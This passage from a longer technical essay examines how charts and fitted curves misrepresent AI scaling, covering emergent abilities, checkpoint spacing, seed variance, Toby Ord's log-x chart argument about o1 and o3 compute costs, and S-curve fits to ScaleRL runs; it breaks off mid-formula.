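Krajewski and colleagues fitted the curve to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error across 12 benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on GSM8K. In a separate comparison, the direct fit had an average error of 1.5 points, compared with more than 4 points for methods that first predicted loss and then converted it to a score. They attribute the difference to errors in the first stage that the second stage amplifies.

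These results answer only part of Wei's question. The fits excluded models that scored less than 5 points above chance, and the method became reliable only above a minimum amount of compute, which differed between tasks. The method predicts how far a rise will continue once it is visible, which is easier than predicting when one will begin.

One approach to the harder problem is to fine-tune small models on a task, so that the ability appears earlier, and fit a law to how the starting point moves. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes this method among others that use loss or related measures. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) criticizes the usual S-shaped conversion from loss to accuracy as too rigid, because it assumes that average loss alone is enough to predict accuracy on every task. The paper instead trains a network on the losses of individual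 tokens and on earlier accuracy scores.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, cite an earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably, and conclude that carefully chosen metrics reduce this irregularity but don't eliminate it. Even for loss, their experiments with models of 4 to 34 million parameters showed no scaling law when they tried four training configurations per size, and an accurate one appeared only with 256. They rely on the finding that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, but researchers who know the loss in advance still can't tell from it which abilities a model will have.

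## What happens between the measured points

If one model scores at chance and the next scores far above it, the rise happened somewhere in the gap between them. It may have filled the whole gap or only a thousandth of it. Two neighbouring points therefore give an upper limit on how long the rise took, but no lower limit. Any smooth curve through both points must also be at least as steep, somewhere in the gap, as the straight line between them.

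That straight line can also mislead readers about where scores turn upward, because its corner always falls on a model that somebody trained. On GPT-3's three-digit addition chart, the corner is at 6.7 billion parameters, but the true curve could have turned upward anywhere between there and 13 billion.

### Gaps between models

The roughly eightfold gaps between PaLM's three models look small on a logarithmic axis, where each spans a little less than one power of ten. The table compares the last gap in five model families, using compute figures from Wei and colleagues.

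| Family | Two largest models (parameters) | Ratio of compute | Width on a logarithmic axis (decades) | Extra operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 69 billion, 137 billion | 4.6 | 0.66 | 4.3 × 10²³ |
| PaLM | 62 billion, 540 billion | 8.7 | 0.94 | 2.2 × 10²⁴ |
| GPT-3 | 13 billion, 175 billion | 13.6 | 1.13 | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| Gopher | 7.1 billion, 280 billion | 43 | 1.63 | 5.3 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | 7.1 billion, 70 billion | 66 | 1.82 | 5.5 × 10²³ |

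PaLM's gap in training compute is the second narrowest as a ratio but by far the widest as a difference. On Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models did no better than chance with one worked example. PaLM's score jumped between 62 billion and 540 billion parameters. That rise could have been spread over as many as 2.2 × 10²⁴ additional operations, about seven times the training compute of the largest GPT-3 model. On MMLU, the 7-billion-parameter Gopher and Chinchilla models scored around 25%, which is chance, and the next models up scored far higher. Those rises could have been spread over as much as a 43-fold increase in compute for Gopher and a 66-fold increase for Chinchilla.

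Schaeffer and colleagues list three causes of apparent emergence: the choice of score, too few test questions, and too few large models. In one of their image experiments, all-or-nothing scoring created a jump that looked especially sudden when they plotted only a few network sizes.

In his blog post, Wei responds to the complaint that there are too few points, and that accuracy would surely rise smoothly if developers trained models at every size, since one extra parameter is unlikely to raise a million-parameter model's accuracy from 50% to 90%. Wei agrees in theory, but notes that nobody has models so closely spaced. He adds that even if the curve were smooth, the later rise would still be unpredictable. He contrasts this with GPT-4's loss on some evaluations, which researchers can predict from models trained with roughly a thousandth of the compute.

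In his reply, he defends the claim that abilities emerge unpredictably but largely gives up the claim that they emerge sharply. If the curve might be smooth between the published points, those points can't show that the ability appeared quickly.

### Filling the gaps with checkpoints

Checkpoints saved during training give partial evidence about what happens between the measured points. Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, tested checkpoints of Meta's OPT models at six sizes from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. They selected six BIG-Bench tasks on which scores jumped from one finished model to another. During training, scores on the same tasks fluctuated a good deal but trended smoothly upward.

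Scores on the six tasks improved greatly once perplexity fell below 8. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, so a perplexity of 8 is a loss of about 2.1. At a given perplexity, models of different sizes had similar scores.

This is good evidence that some jumps between finished models come from sparse sampling, but a checkpoint can't replace the missing finished model. At equal compute, smaller OPT models outscored larger ones, except for the smallest model. A partly trained 175-billion-parameter model would therefore probably score lower than a finished model that used the same compute. The checkpoints show that the large model learned gradually, but they don't show how steeply scores would rise across a denser series of finished models.

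### The breakthroughness score

The emergence score that Schaeffer and colleagues used comes from the creators of BIG-Bench, who called it "breakthroughness". Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, give the same formula:

$$B = \frac{\operatorname{sign}(\arg\max_i y_i - \arg\min_i y_i)\,(\max_i y_i - \min_i y_i)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{median}_i\,(y_{i+1}-y_i)^2}}.$$

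Here $y_i$ is the score of the $i$-th model in order of size. The numerator is the total change in score, negative if the best score came first, and the denominator is the typical step, measured by a median. One huge step barely affects a median, so a long flat stretch followed by a jump gives a high value. A companion score, linearity, uses the mean instead, so one huge step lowers the score.

Suppose six models score 1, 2, 3, 5, 45 and 47%. The steps between scores are 1, 1, 2, 40 and 2 points, so the median step is 2 and the total range is 46, which gives $B = 23$. The table keeps these scores but changes the model sizes, which the formula uses only to order the scores.

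| Model sizes (billions of parameters) | Increase in size across the 40-point jump | Gain per decade during the jump (points) | Breakthroughness | Linearity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 8.08, 16 | 1% | 9,300 | 23 | 2.6 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 | twofold | 133 | 23 | 2.6 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 8,000, 16,000 | thousandfold | 13 | 23 | 2.6 |

The first jump is about 700 times as steep as the last, but both get the same breakthroughness score. In effect, the formula spaces the models equally, as a logarithmic axis does when each model is the same multiple of the one before. The score therefore can't measure how much extra compute a jump took.

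Training more models can change $B$. Suppose developers fill the gap with four more models, which score 13, 21, 29 and 37%. The median step rises to 8 points and $B$ falls from 23 to 5.75, although the underlying ability is the same. Adding models in the flat stretch would instead lower the median step and raise $B$.

The score is also unreliable for very short series. PaLM has only three models, so there are only two steps between them. The median of two numbers is their mean, which makes breakthroughness and linearity identical. Two equal steps give a value of 2, while no gain followed by a jump gives 1.4, so steady improvement gets the higher breakthroughness.

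Very small changes near zero can matter just as much. GPT-3's four-digit addition scores give $B = 510$ because the median step is 0.05 percentage points, or one correct answer in 2,000. If the 350-million-parameter model had missed the one sum it got right, the median step would be zero and $B$ would be infinite.

### What Pythia's checkpoints can resolve

Within a training run, the checkpoint schedule limits what a chart can show. Biderman and colleagues saved Pythia's checkpoints at powers of two up to step 512 and then every 1,000 steps to 143,000. A rise shorter than the gap between two checkpoints can fall entirely between them, but any longer rise must include at least one checkpoint. The widths below are for charts 100 millimetres wide, with the logarithmic axis starting at step 1 and the linear axis at zero.

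| Neighbouring checkpoints (steps) | Ratio | Difference (steps) | Logarithmic axis (mm) | Linear axis (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 1 | 5.8 | 0.0007 |
| 256 and 512 | 2 | 256 | 5.8 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 and 2,000 | 2 | 1,000 | 5.8 | 0.7 |
| 10,000 and 11,000 | 1.1 | 1,000 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 142,000 and 143,000 | 1.007 | 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.7 |

The checkpoints are a thousand times closer together at the start than at the end when their spacing is measured in steps, but about a hundred times closer together at the end when it is measured in decades (factors of ten). A late transition can therefore look much narrower than an early one on a logarithmic axis only because the late checkpoints are closer together there.

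Suppose two skills each appear while the step count grows by a quarter, one from step 300 to step 375 and the other from step 100,000 to step 125,000. The first rise falls between the checkpoints at 256 and 512, so the chart shows a single straight segment three times as wide as the real rise. The second rise has 24 checkpoints between its start and end, enough to trace its shape. Someone looking at the points would call the first a jump and the second a gradual climb, although the step count grows by the same ratio in both.

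The spacing also limits how precisely researchers can date a change. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, the estimated date is the midpoint between two checkpoints, so for most of the run it can be off by up to 500 steps. Sparse checkpoints can also make separate changes look simultaneous. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) describes a language model that seemed to get better at using contexts of every length at once, while a modified version improved at one length after another. The first model's changes came later in training, when checkpoints were further apart, and the paper cautions that this might be why they seemed to coincide.

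### Many runs at one size

Most across-model plots have one model at each size, so they don't show how much chance affected the result. To measure this, Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They used 200 random seeds at each model size. The seed determines a network's initial parameters and the order of its training data.

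At many sizes the scores formed two clusters, with some models succeeding and others failing. As the networks grew, the most common score jumped from low to high at a certain size, but the mean rose more gradually. The mean is

$$\bar{y} = s\,y_{\text{success}} + (1-s)\,y_{\text{failure}},$$

where $s$ is the share of runs that succeed and the two $y$ terms are the average scores within each cluster. If successful runs score 100% and failed ones score zero, a mean of 50% describes none of them.

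Suppose the chance of success at five increasing model sizes is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90%. Averaged over many runs, the success rate rises by 20 percentage points from each size to the next. A researcher who trains only one model at each size would see a single jump from failure to success 57% of the time, and it could fall between any two neighboring sizes. The scores would fall at least once as size increased 41% of the time, and would all be the same the other 2%. A single jump shows a real difference between two models, but its position depends partly on luck.

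Zhao and colleagues found both kinds of curve in a second task, counting upward from one number to another, with 250 seeds at each size. When they joined each seed's results across sizes, one seed's curve jumped and another's was close to a straight line. They picked these two seeds because the first had the highest breakthroughness and the second the highest linearity. Sharing a seed does not meaningfully connect networks of different sizes, so each curve is a series of separate draws.

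Chance can even create a dip. On the counting task, mean accuracy fell and then rose as the networks got wider, because the share of runs that succeeded temporarily fell. Average accuracy among the successful runs improved throughout.

The addition task also had a real threshold. Highly successful runs suddenly appeared when the researchers increased the number of layers from two to three. Most runs succeeded only at larger sizes, so a chart with one run at each size would probably show the threshold at too large a size.

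The two clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure of loss, so strict scoring didn't create them. They also appeared on MMLU. Training many large models from scratch would have cost too much, so the researchers took Qwen2.5 models, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random weights, and trained them further. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the training data, the 80 versions of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into a group near zero and a group at 25% or above. All the 1.5-billion-parameter versions scored around chance or better.

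The MMLU result is weaker evidence about how knowledge or reasoning emerges, because the models near zero hadn't learned the answer format and all the versions shared most of their original training. Averaging doesn't always produce a smooth curve. In a test of English grammar, the mean over 80 seeds jumped from near zero to 80% when the researchers raised the share of one type of sentence in part of the training data to 10%.

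### Many skills in one curve

Averaging over skills can hide jumps even within a single run. If a model learns 100 skills one after another, each within 1,000 steps, its average score over 100,000 steps rises in a nearly straight line. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea to explain why total loss follows a power law. It assumes that a model's knowledge consists of separate pieces, each either learned or not, and that the model learns the most frequently useful pieces first. If piece number $k$ is useful with a frequency proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, the loss above its floor after $n$ pieces is proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$, so the many small jumps add up to something close to a smooth power law.

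The paper tested this on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network had to tell whether three particular digits in a string of 0s and 1s contained an odd number of 1s. The subtasks varied in frequency, with $\alpha = 0.4$. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different subtasks, while the average loss fell smoothly.

The theory also shows why later jumps are harder to see on a logarithmic axis. If the time needed to learn a piece is inversely proportional to its frequency, the model learns piece $k$ at a step proportional to $k^{1.4}$. The first two pieces are then 0.42 of a decade apart, while pieces 100 and 101 are only 0.006 of a decade apart. Measured in steps, the later gap is about five times as long as the first. But piece 100 lowers the average loss by only about 1/630 as much as piece 1, so its jump would be hard to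 see on a linear axis too.

Real language models fit this picture less well. Michaud and colleagues measured Pythia models' losses on about 10 million tokens. The loss on some tokens dropped at one model size, but on most it fell at several sizes. The researchers suggest that predicting a token of the latter kind draws on several pieces of knowledge, but gradual learning of a single skill could produce the same curve.

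Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, try to separate such overlapping changes. They trained a model to add three-digit numbers and grouped examples whose losses changed at similar times. This recovered the digit positions but not the skill of carrying a 1. They could detect that skill only when they also split each change in loss by the direction in which the model's parameters had moved. They date each breakthrough to the point where the curve accelerates most. Even a gradual curve has such a point, so the date alone doesn't show that the model learned to carry suddenly.

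## Straight lines and fitted curves on a compute axis

Most people who read a chart draw a line or curve through the results and extend it to amounts of compute that nobody has used yet. On log-x charts the line is often straight. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that a straight line is a sign of rapidly worsening returns, even though it looks like steady progress. Each additional point of score along the line requires multiplying the compute by the same factor, so the compute needed grows exponentially with the score.

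Ord proposed the name "log-x chart" because the standard term, "linear-log", is easy to confuse with "log-linear". A log-x chart shows logarithmic growth as a straight line, which makes it look healthy. Ord contrasts this with the usual chart of Moore's law, where a logarithmic vertical axis turns exponential growth in transistor counts into a straight line and makes it look modest. He also calls log-x charts rare in science and technology, but this overlooks the dose–response charts used in toxicology.

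### What each further point costs

Ord's main example is a pair of charts from OpenAI's introduction of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Both show accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics competition for elite high-school students. One has the compute used for reinforcement learning (RL) on its horizontal axis. RL is a stage of training in which a model attempts problems and learns from the scores they receive. The other has inference compute, which a finished model uses to produce an answer, mostly by writing out a longer chain of reasoning. On both charts, accuracy rises in a nearly straight line.

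OpenAI left the numbers off the horizontal axes, but Ord estimates in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) that each axis spans almost exactly a factor of 100 in compute. On the inference chart, accuracy rises from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points per tenfold increase in compute. The RL line is about half as steep, rising from roughly 33% to 66%. At that slope, Ord estimates, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL compute.

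If a line gains $b$ points per decade of compute, each further point requires $10^{1/b}$ times as much compute. The table shows the result for both lines, with the compute at 20% accuracy set to one unit in each column.

| | Inference compute | RL training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Gain per decade (points) | 30 | 15 |
| Factor for each further point | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| Extra units to go from 20% to 21% | 0.08 | 0.17 |
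| Extra units to go from 79% to 80% | 7.4 | 1,420 |
| Total units at 80% | 100 | 10,000 |

Each additional point takes 8% more compute, and these increases compound. Halving the slope squares the total multiple of compute needed for a given gain, rather than doubling it.

### Brute force draws the same line

Brute force typically requires exponentially rising compute, so Ord compared o1 with a brute-force method. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Bradley Brown and colleagues ran language models up to thousands of times on the same problem and kept the best answer. This works when solutions are easy to check. Their results also looked fairly straight on log-x charts between about 20% and 80%.

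A short calculation shows why. If one attempt solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts solves it is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

The chance of solving a single hard problem at least once rises from 20% to 80% when the number of attempts grows about sevenfold. A benchmark's average score needs a larger increase in attempts to rise by the same amount, because its problems differ in difficulty. Suppose as many problems have a chance of success per attempt between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and so on down. Each tenfold increase in attempts brings roughly the same number of new problems within reach, so the average rises in a straight line on a logarithmic axis, although the model hasn't changed.

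A straight line therefore doesn't show whether a model is reasoning better or just making more attempts. Ord guesses that o1 does better than brute force, but says OpenAI's charts provide little evidence of it. Reducing the compute needed by a constant factor only moves the line to the left, and he would be more impressed by a steeper line or a higher plateau. His example of a steeper line is alpha–beta pruning, a technique that lets game-playing programs skip moves that cannot affect the result. It halves the exponent in the compute required and so doubles the slope on a log-x chart.

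### Reading a slope from an unlabelled axis

Ord's figure of 10,000 is very sensitive to the slope. A rise from 33% to 66% over two decades is 16.5 points per decade, and at that rate a 60-point gain takes about 4,300 times the compute. He checked his estimate against a later OpenAI chart that adds o3, the next model in the series. On that chart, accuracy rises from about 26% to 88% over four decades of RL compute, which implies a factor of about 7,400 for the same gain. The finding that RL needs nearly twice as many decades as inference looks sound, but the multiple is uncertain by a factor of two or more.

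That uncertainty grows when Ord extends the argument. He takes earlier estimates that a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute is worth about a 100-fold increase in training compute, which is roughly the jump from one GPT generation to the next. He then doubles the number of decades to get a 1,000,000-fold increase in RL compute for the same improvement. If the slope is 16.5 points per decade instead of 15, the increase is about 280,000-fold. The Unjournal's *AI Safety & Governance Evaluation* (2026), from a group that organizes public reviews of research, describes the estimate as a chain of visual inferences from charts with redacted axes. In April 2026 the group knew of no independent audit.

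Ord's point about budgets holds whatever the exact slope is. Increasing RL compute from 1% to 10% of the compute used for pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, raises total training compute by only 9%. Once the two stages use equal compute, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. Both increases have the same width on a logarithmic axis of RL compute. Ord estimates that by October 2025 developers had scaled RL about a million-fold while at most doubling total training compute. Another million-fold increase would multiply the total by about a million.

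### o3 without a fair comparison

A log-x chart can also make a large difference in spending between two models look small. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 set a record on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that are easy for people but that most language models could not then solve. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that o3 scored 75.7% on a cheaper setting and 87.5% on an expensive one. The best o1 result on the chart was 32%.

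Ord notes that o3's cheaper setting used more than 10 times as much inference compute as o1 on its low setting, and its expensive setting more than 1,000 times as much. At the expensive setting, each puzzle cost about $3,000, while an untrained person could solve one for about $3. Nobody published results for the two models at the same cost, so readers can't tell how much of the gain came from a better model and how much from extra spending. When Ord connected each model's points, o3 seemed to lie on a better line, but he regards this as weak evidence.

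The two o3 results are roughly two decades apart in compute. Between them the score rose by 11.8 points, or about 6 per decade, compared with 30 on o1's inference chart. Scores normally flatten somewhat as they approach 100%, so this slope can't be compared with o1's slope at lower scores. OpenAI had also trained the tested version of o3 on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training.

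ARC Prize responded to the cost problem by requiring reported results to include efficiency. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* covers a later benchmark in which AI agents explore unfamiliar interactive environments. The leaderboard plots scores against cost per task and joins the points for one model at several reasoning levels, which gives the overlapping curves that Ord wanted. These curves typically flatten as reasoning time increases.

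### How quickly the cost fell

Ord expected the cost of o3's high score to fall by a factor of 1,000 in about five years. He multiplied a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms by a 1.4-fold yearly fall in the price of compute to get a combined fall in cost of about fourfold a year. On this view, people could afford the December 2024 result in 2030.

The cost fell much faster. In December 2025, ARC Prize reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 90.5% on the same benchmark for $11.64 a task, about 1/260 of Ord's $3,000. At a fourfold yearly fall, a drop of that size would have taken four years instead of one. If the price kept falling at the average rate given below, it would be under $3 within another year.

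Other estimates of the general trend vary widely. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) summarizes a reply to Ord from Epoch AI, which accepted his logic but disputed his assumption that the extra inference cost would persist. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study that found token prices at a fixed level of performance fell 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, and another that measured the cost of a correct answer on two mathematics tests. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of a given benchmark score fell about 13-fold a year on average.

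| Estimate | Fall in cost per year | Time for a 1,000-fold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on AIME 2024 | 3.2-fold | 5.9 years |
| Ord's assumption | 4-fold | 5.0 years |
| Epoch AI's reply to Ord | 5-fold to 10-fold | 3.0 to 4.3 years |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | 13-fold | 2.7 years |
| Correct answers on MATH 500 | 24.5-fold | 2.2 years |
| Token prices at fixed performance | 10-fold to 1,000-fold | 1.0 to 3.0 years |

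Ord's estimate of five years is near the slow end of the table. His general warning still holds, because o3's score in December 2024 reflected enormous spending as well as a better model. But his estimated wait was about twice as long as it should have been, and he may have undervalued leftward shifts of the curve. If costs fall 13-fold in a year, the curve moves left by 1.1 factors of ten. On a line that gains 30 points per factor of ten, someone with a fixed budget would gain about 33 points a year for as long as the line stayed straight.

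### Replies to Ord

In February 2026, forum readers discussed the whole series of essays in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, which Tremlett and Ord (2026) opened for questions. Few replies dispute the arithmetic of the log-x chart. The disagreement is mostly about what it implies for future progress.

A LessWrong post, *thoughts on toby ords ai scaling series*, accepts that recent benchmark scores overstate progress per dollar, but gives reasons to doubt that AI progress is about to stall. Long trends often consist of several S-curves, each taking over as the last one flattens. Developers had already moved from pretraining to RL and inference, and they might find another approach. Even without one, the yearly gains Ord assumes would make a fixed amount of spending ten times as effective every 1.6 years. Ord agreed in the discussion that new approaches might keep arriving. He thought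 scaling would contribute roughly half as much to progress as it had since 2020, and he expected appreciable slowing from 2027.

Another objection is that the vertical axis shows benchmark points, which do not measure value. The LessWrong post suggests that a $100,000 query might solve a research problem that no number of $100 queries could. If so, the most expensive points on a chart could be the most valuable. Ord had allowed for this in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), writing that financial returns might grow much faster than technical scores. He was less persuaded by an OpenAI chart showing compute and revenue both tripling each year, because revenue growth may determine how much compute the company can buy.

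Some replies challenged the division between inference and training. Developers can have a model use a lot of compute to reason through problems, keep the correct answers and train the next model on them. The compute used for that reasoning then becomes a one-off part of training, and later users get the benefit with less inference compute. Ord's comparison of slopes doesn't account for this.

The Unjournal also lists later experiments that complicate his account of RL. The most detailed are by Khatri and colleagues, whose charts have numbers on the axis.

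### A fitted curve for 100,000 GPU-hours

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours for RL, mostly to train an 8-billion-parameter language model to solve mathematics problems. They compared design choices in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours and combined the best into a recipe called ScaleRL. They then returned one choice at a time to its earlier setting, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, to see whether each still helped. The longest run used 100,000 GPU-hours. To measure progress, they held out 1,000 problems from training and had the model attempt each one 16 times every 100 training steps.

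They described the pass rate $R_C$, the share of correct attempts after compute $C$, with the saturating curve from earlier:

$$\frac{R_C-R_0}{A-R_0}=\frac{1}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting pass rate, $A$ is the ceiling, and the midpoint $C_{\text{mid}}$ takes the place of $K$.

For the longest run, the researchers fitted the curve to results from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 100,000. The later results followed the extension closely. The fit had $B = 1.70$, a midpoint of 10,909 GPU-hours and a ceiling of 0.645, so further training with this recipe should not raise the pass rate above about 64.5%.

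The 10–90 ratio is $81^{1/1.70}$, or about 13. On the fitted curve, the model makes 10% of its gain by 3,000 GPU-hours and 90% by about 39,700. The remaining 60% of the run's compute adds less than 8% of the gain. On a logarithmic axis from 1,500 to 100,000 GPU-hours, that 60% takes up only 22% of the width.

A ratio of 13 is consistent with Ord's factor of 10,000 because the two cover different ranges. Ord measured a climb between two fixed scores, 20% and 80%, while the 10–90 ratio covers only the gain that a particular recipe can produce. The ScaleRL run levels off at 64.5%, so it would never reach 80% on its own test problems, even with 10,000 times the compute.

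However, the ceiling can change with the training recipe and the model. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the network's final layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. A larger model, Llama-4 Scout, had a fitted ceiling of 0.71 and overtook the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of the smaller model's RL compute. If the recipe and model matter this much, a single slope from OpenAI's charts can't represent RL in general.

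### Where growth starts to slow

Khatri and colleagues describe their S-curve as slow at first, then sharply accelerating, then flat. The curve has this shape on a logarithmic axis, where it is steepest at the midpoint. On a linear axis, it is steepest earlier, after $(B-1)/2B$, or 21%, of the gain. The fitted curve reaches this point at about 4,900 GPU-hours, which is 0.45 times the midpoint and 5% of the way through the run. Each GPU-hour then adds less, and by the midpoint it adds 31% less than at the peak.

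The fit begins at 1,500 GPU-hours, so it includes about 3,400 GPU-hours of acceleration, which ends at around 4,900. Only two or three tests would fall in this period. The run took about 7,400 steps at an average of 13.5 GPU-hours each, and tests came roughly every 100 steps, or 1,350 GPU-hours.

Khatri and colleagues excluded the earliest results because the pass rate in most runs rises quickly and almost linearly for about 1,500 GPU-hours before it settles onto the S-curve. The slow start of an S-curve therefore doesn't match the early data in most runs. They also tried a fit that begins at 5,000 GPU-hours, just after the inflection point, and got $B = 1.67$ with the same ceiling. That is reassuring about the forecast, but it also shows that the later, slowing part of the run can determine the whole curve, so the early acceleration comes largely from the formula.

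In some of the other runs, the fitted curve stops speeding up before the usual 1,500-hour start of the fit.

| Run | Midpoint (GPU-hours) | $B$ | Ceiling | 10–90 ratio | Growth starts to slow at (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 | 9.9 | 1,390 |
| Larger batches (the longest run) | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 | 13 | 4,930 |
| Longer answers | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 | 10 | 6,040 |
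| Llama-4 Scout | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 | 14 | 1,810 |
| Mathematics and code, scored on code | 1,675 | 1.09 | 0.615 | 56 | 90 |

For the standard recipe, the curve over the fitted range would look S-shaped on a logarithmic compute axis but would show only slowing growth on a linear one.

The table also shows why early results can mislead. Larger batches and longer answers each raise the ceiling but move the midpoint to more than four times as much compute, so each looks worse than the standard recipe at first and overtakes it later.

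### Different curves through the same points

The forecast depends on the type of curve as well as the data. Khatri and colleagues also fitted the longest run with a power law,

$$R_C=A-\frac{D}{C^B},$$

in which $D$ is a constant. Using the same results, from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, it predicted a ceiling of 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually get every attempt right. When the fit began at 5,000 GPU-hours, the predicted ceiling dropped to 0.74. The S-curve gave 0.645 both times, and the actual results levelled off near 0.65.

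The two formulas agree only late in a run, when compute is far above the midpoint. There, the share of the gain still missing on the S-curve is close to the power law $(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B$. At 50,000 GPU-hours, 7.0% of the gain is missing on the S-curve and 7.5% on this power law, but at the midpoint the figures are 50% and 100%. A power law fitted to the earlier results as well must therefore bend more gently, which leads to a higher ceiling.

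The comparison slightly favours the S-curve because the researchers searched for its ceiling only between 0.45 and 0.80, which ruled out a ceiling of 1.0. But the best value was well inside those limits, and the ceiling varied by at most 0.015 either way in three repeats of the standard recipe, so the search limits don't explain the gap between the forecasts.

Even two S-curves can imply different ceilings. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) uses the exact-match formula from earlier, which gives a Gompertz curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute. This is an uneven S that is steepest after 37% of its total gain, rather than 50% as in a symmetrical S-curve. If a score has risen by 30 points when its line on a log-x chart stops getting steeper, the symmetrical curve implies a total gain of 60 points and the Gompertz curve implies about 82.

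Pretraining loss has a similar problem. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fitted a power law to runs spanning more than four orders of magnitude of compute. The exponent was about 0.048 with a low assumed floor under the loss and about 0.074 when the fit allowed a higher floor. A tenfold increase in compute removes about 10% of the loss above the floor in the first case and 16% in the second. With either floor, the single power law also missed the curvature at both ends of the data.

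More data can help to choose between forms. *EdgeBench* (2026) followed five models as they worked on 134 tasks for 12 hours, with time instead of training compute on the horizontal axis. The symmetrical S-curve fitted the average score with less error than the other common S-curves, and with substantially less than a straight line against log time. S-curves fitted to an early part of the data also predicted the rest accurately. The error shrank as the researchers averaged over more tasks, and the pattern was clear only for the average.

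### Where a line and an S-curve part

In October 2026, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* tested how well a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic x-axis and a symmetrical S-curve forecast the same RL runs. The researchers trained two versions of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, one on 48,000 mathematics problems and one on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted the line and the S-curve to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute.

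Within the first 200 steps, the two forms were often almost indistinguishable. For the mathematics model on the 2024 AIME, the S-curve explained 98.1% of the variance and the straight line 98.2%. This is expected, because the middle of an S-curve is nearly straight. A line tangent to the curve at its midpoint is off by only 1.2% of the total gain when the score has risen 30% or 70% of the way, by 4.7% at 80%, and by 15% at 90%. The straight lines on OpenAI's o1 charts are therefore compatible with S-curves that have many different ceilings.

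After step 200, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on both subjects levelled off. The S-curve predicted the second model's later average score, and its mathematics and planning results, better than the straight line did, which overestimated them by a growing margin. Forecasts were fairly reliable for mathematics but less so for coding and planning, where scores were noisier.

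A doubling is only 0.3 of a decade, and longer extrapolations can be much less accurate. A straight line tangent to the midpoint of the curve fitted to the longest ScaleRL run would have reached the ceiling at about 35,000 GPU-hours, where the curve reaches 88% of the possible gain. At 100,000 GPU-hours, the line would have predicted 144% of the possible gain.

Some of the S-curves in the October study also give almost no information about the ceiling. For the mathematics model on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, the best fit had a ceiling of 100%, the highest value allowed, and a midpoint beyond a million GPU-hours. The data covered too little of the curve to determine where it would level off.

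The researchers repeated their fits with training steps in place of GPU-hours. Later steps used more GPU-hours because the model's answers grew longer, so switching units stretched some parts of the axis more than others. The table shows the results for the model trained on both subjects.

| Benchmark | $B$, GPU-hours | $B$, steps | Ceiling, GPU-hours | Ceiling, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 1.00 | 1.33 | 90.4% | 90.9% |
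| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 0.96 | 1.40 | 35.8% | 36.2% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 1.19 | 2.29 | 76.2% | 74.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 0.59 | 1.44 | 48.5% | 38.0% |

The mathematics ceilings barely change, but the predicted ceiling for coding drops by more than 10 points. The change in $B$ also affects whether the fitted curve ever speeds up. On the 2025 AIME, the curve fitted against steps speeds up until it has made 14% of its gain, but a curve fitted to the same scores against GPU-hours slows down from the start.

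## Turning compute into calendar time

Steps and GPU-hours give different curves because they don't grow in proportion to each other, and compute and calendar time can also grow out of proportion. Compute grows at a steady rate during one training run on a fixed set of chips, but it has grown exponentially from one generation of the largest models to the next. The same rise on a scaling curve therefore takes a different amount of time for a developer watching a run than for people watching new models come out.

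### One tenfold rise on two clocks

In a run that performs $r$ operations a day, a rise from 10% to 90% of a score's total gain takes

$$\frac{x_{90}-x_{10}}{r}\ \text{days}.$$

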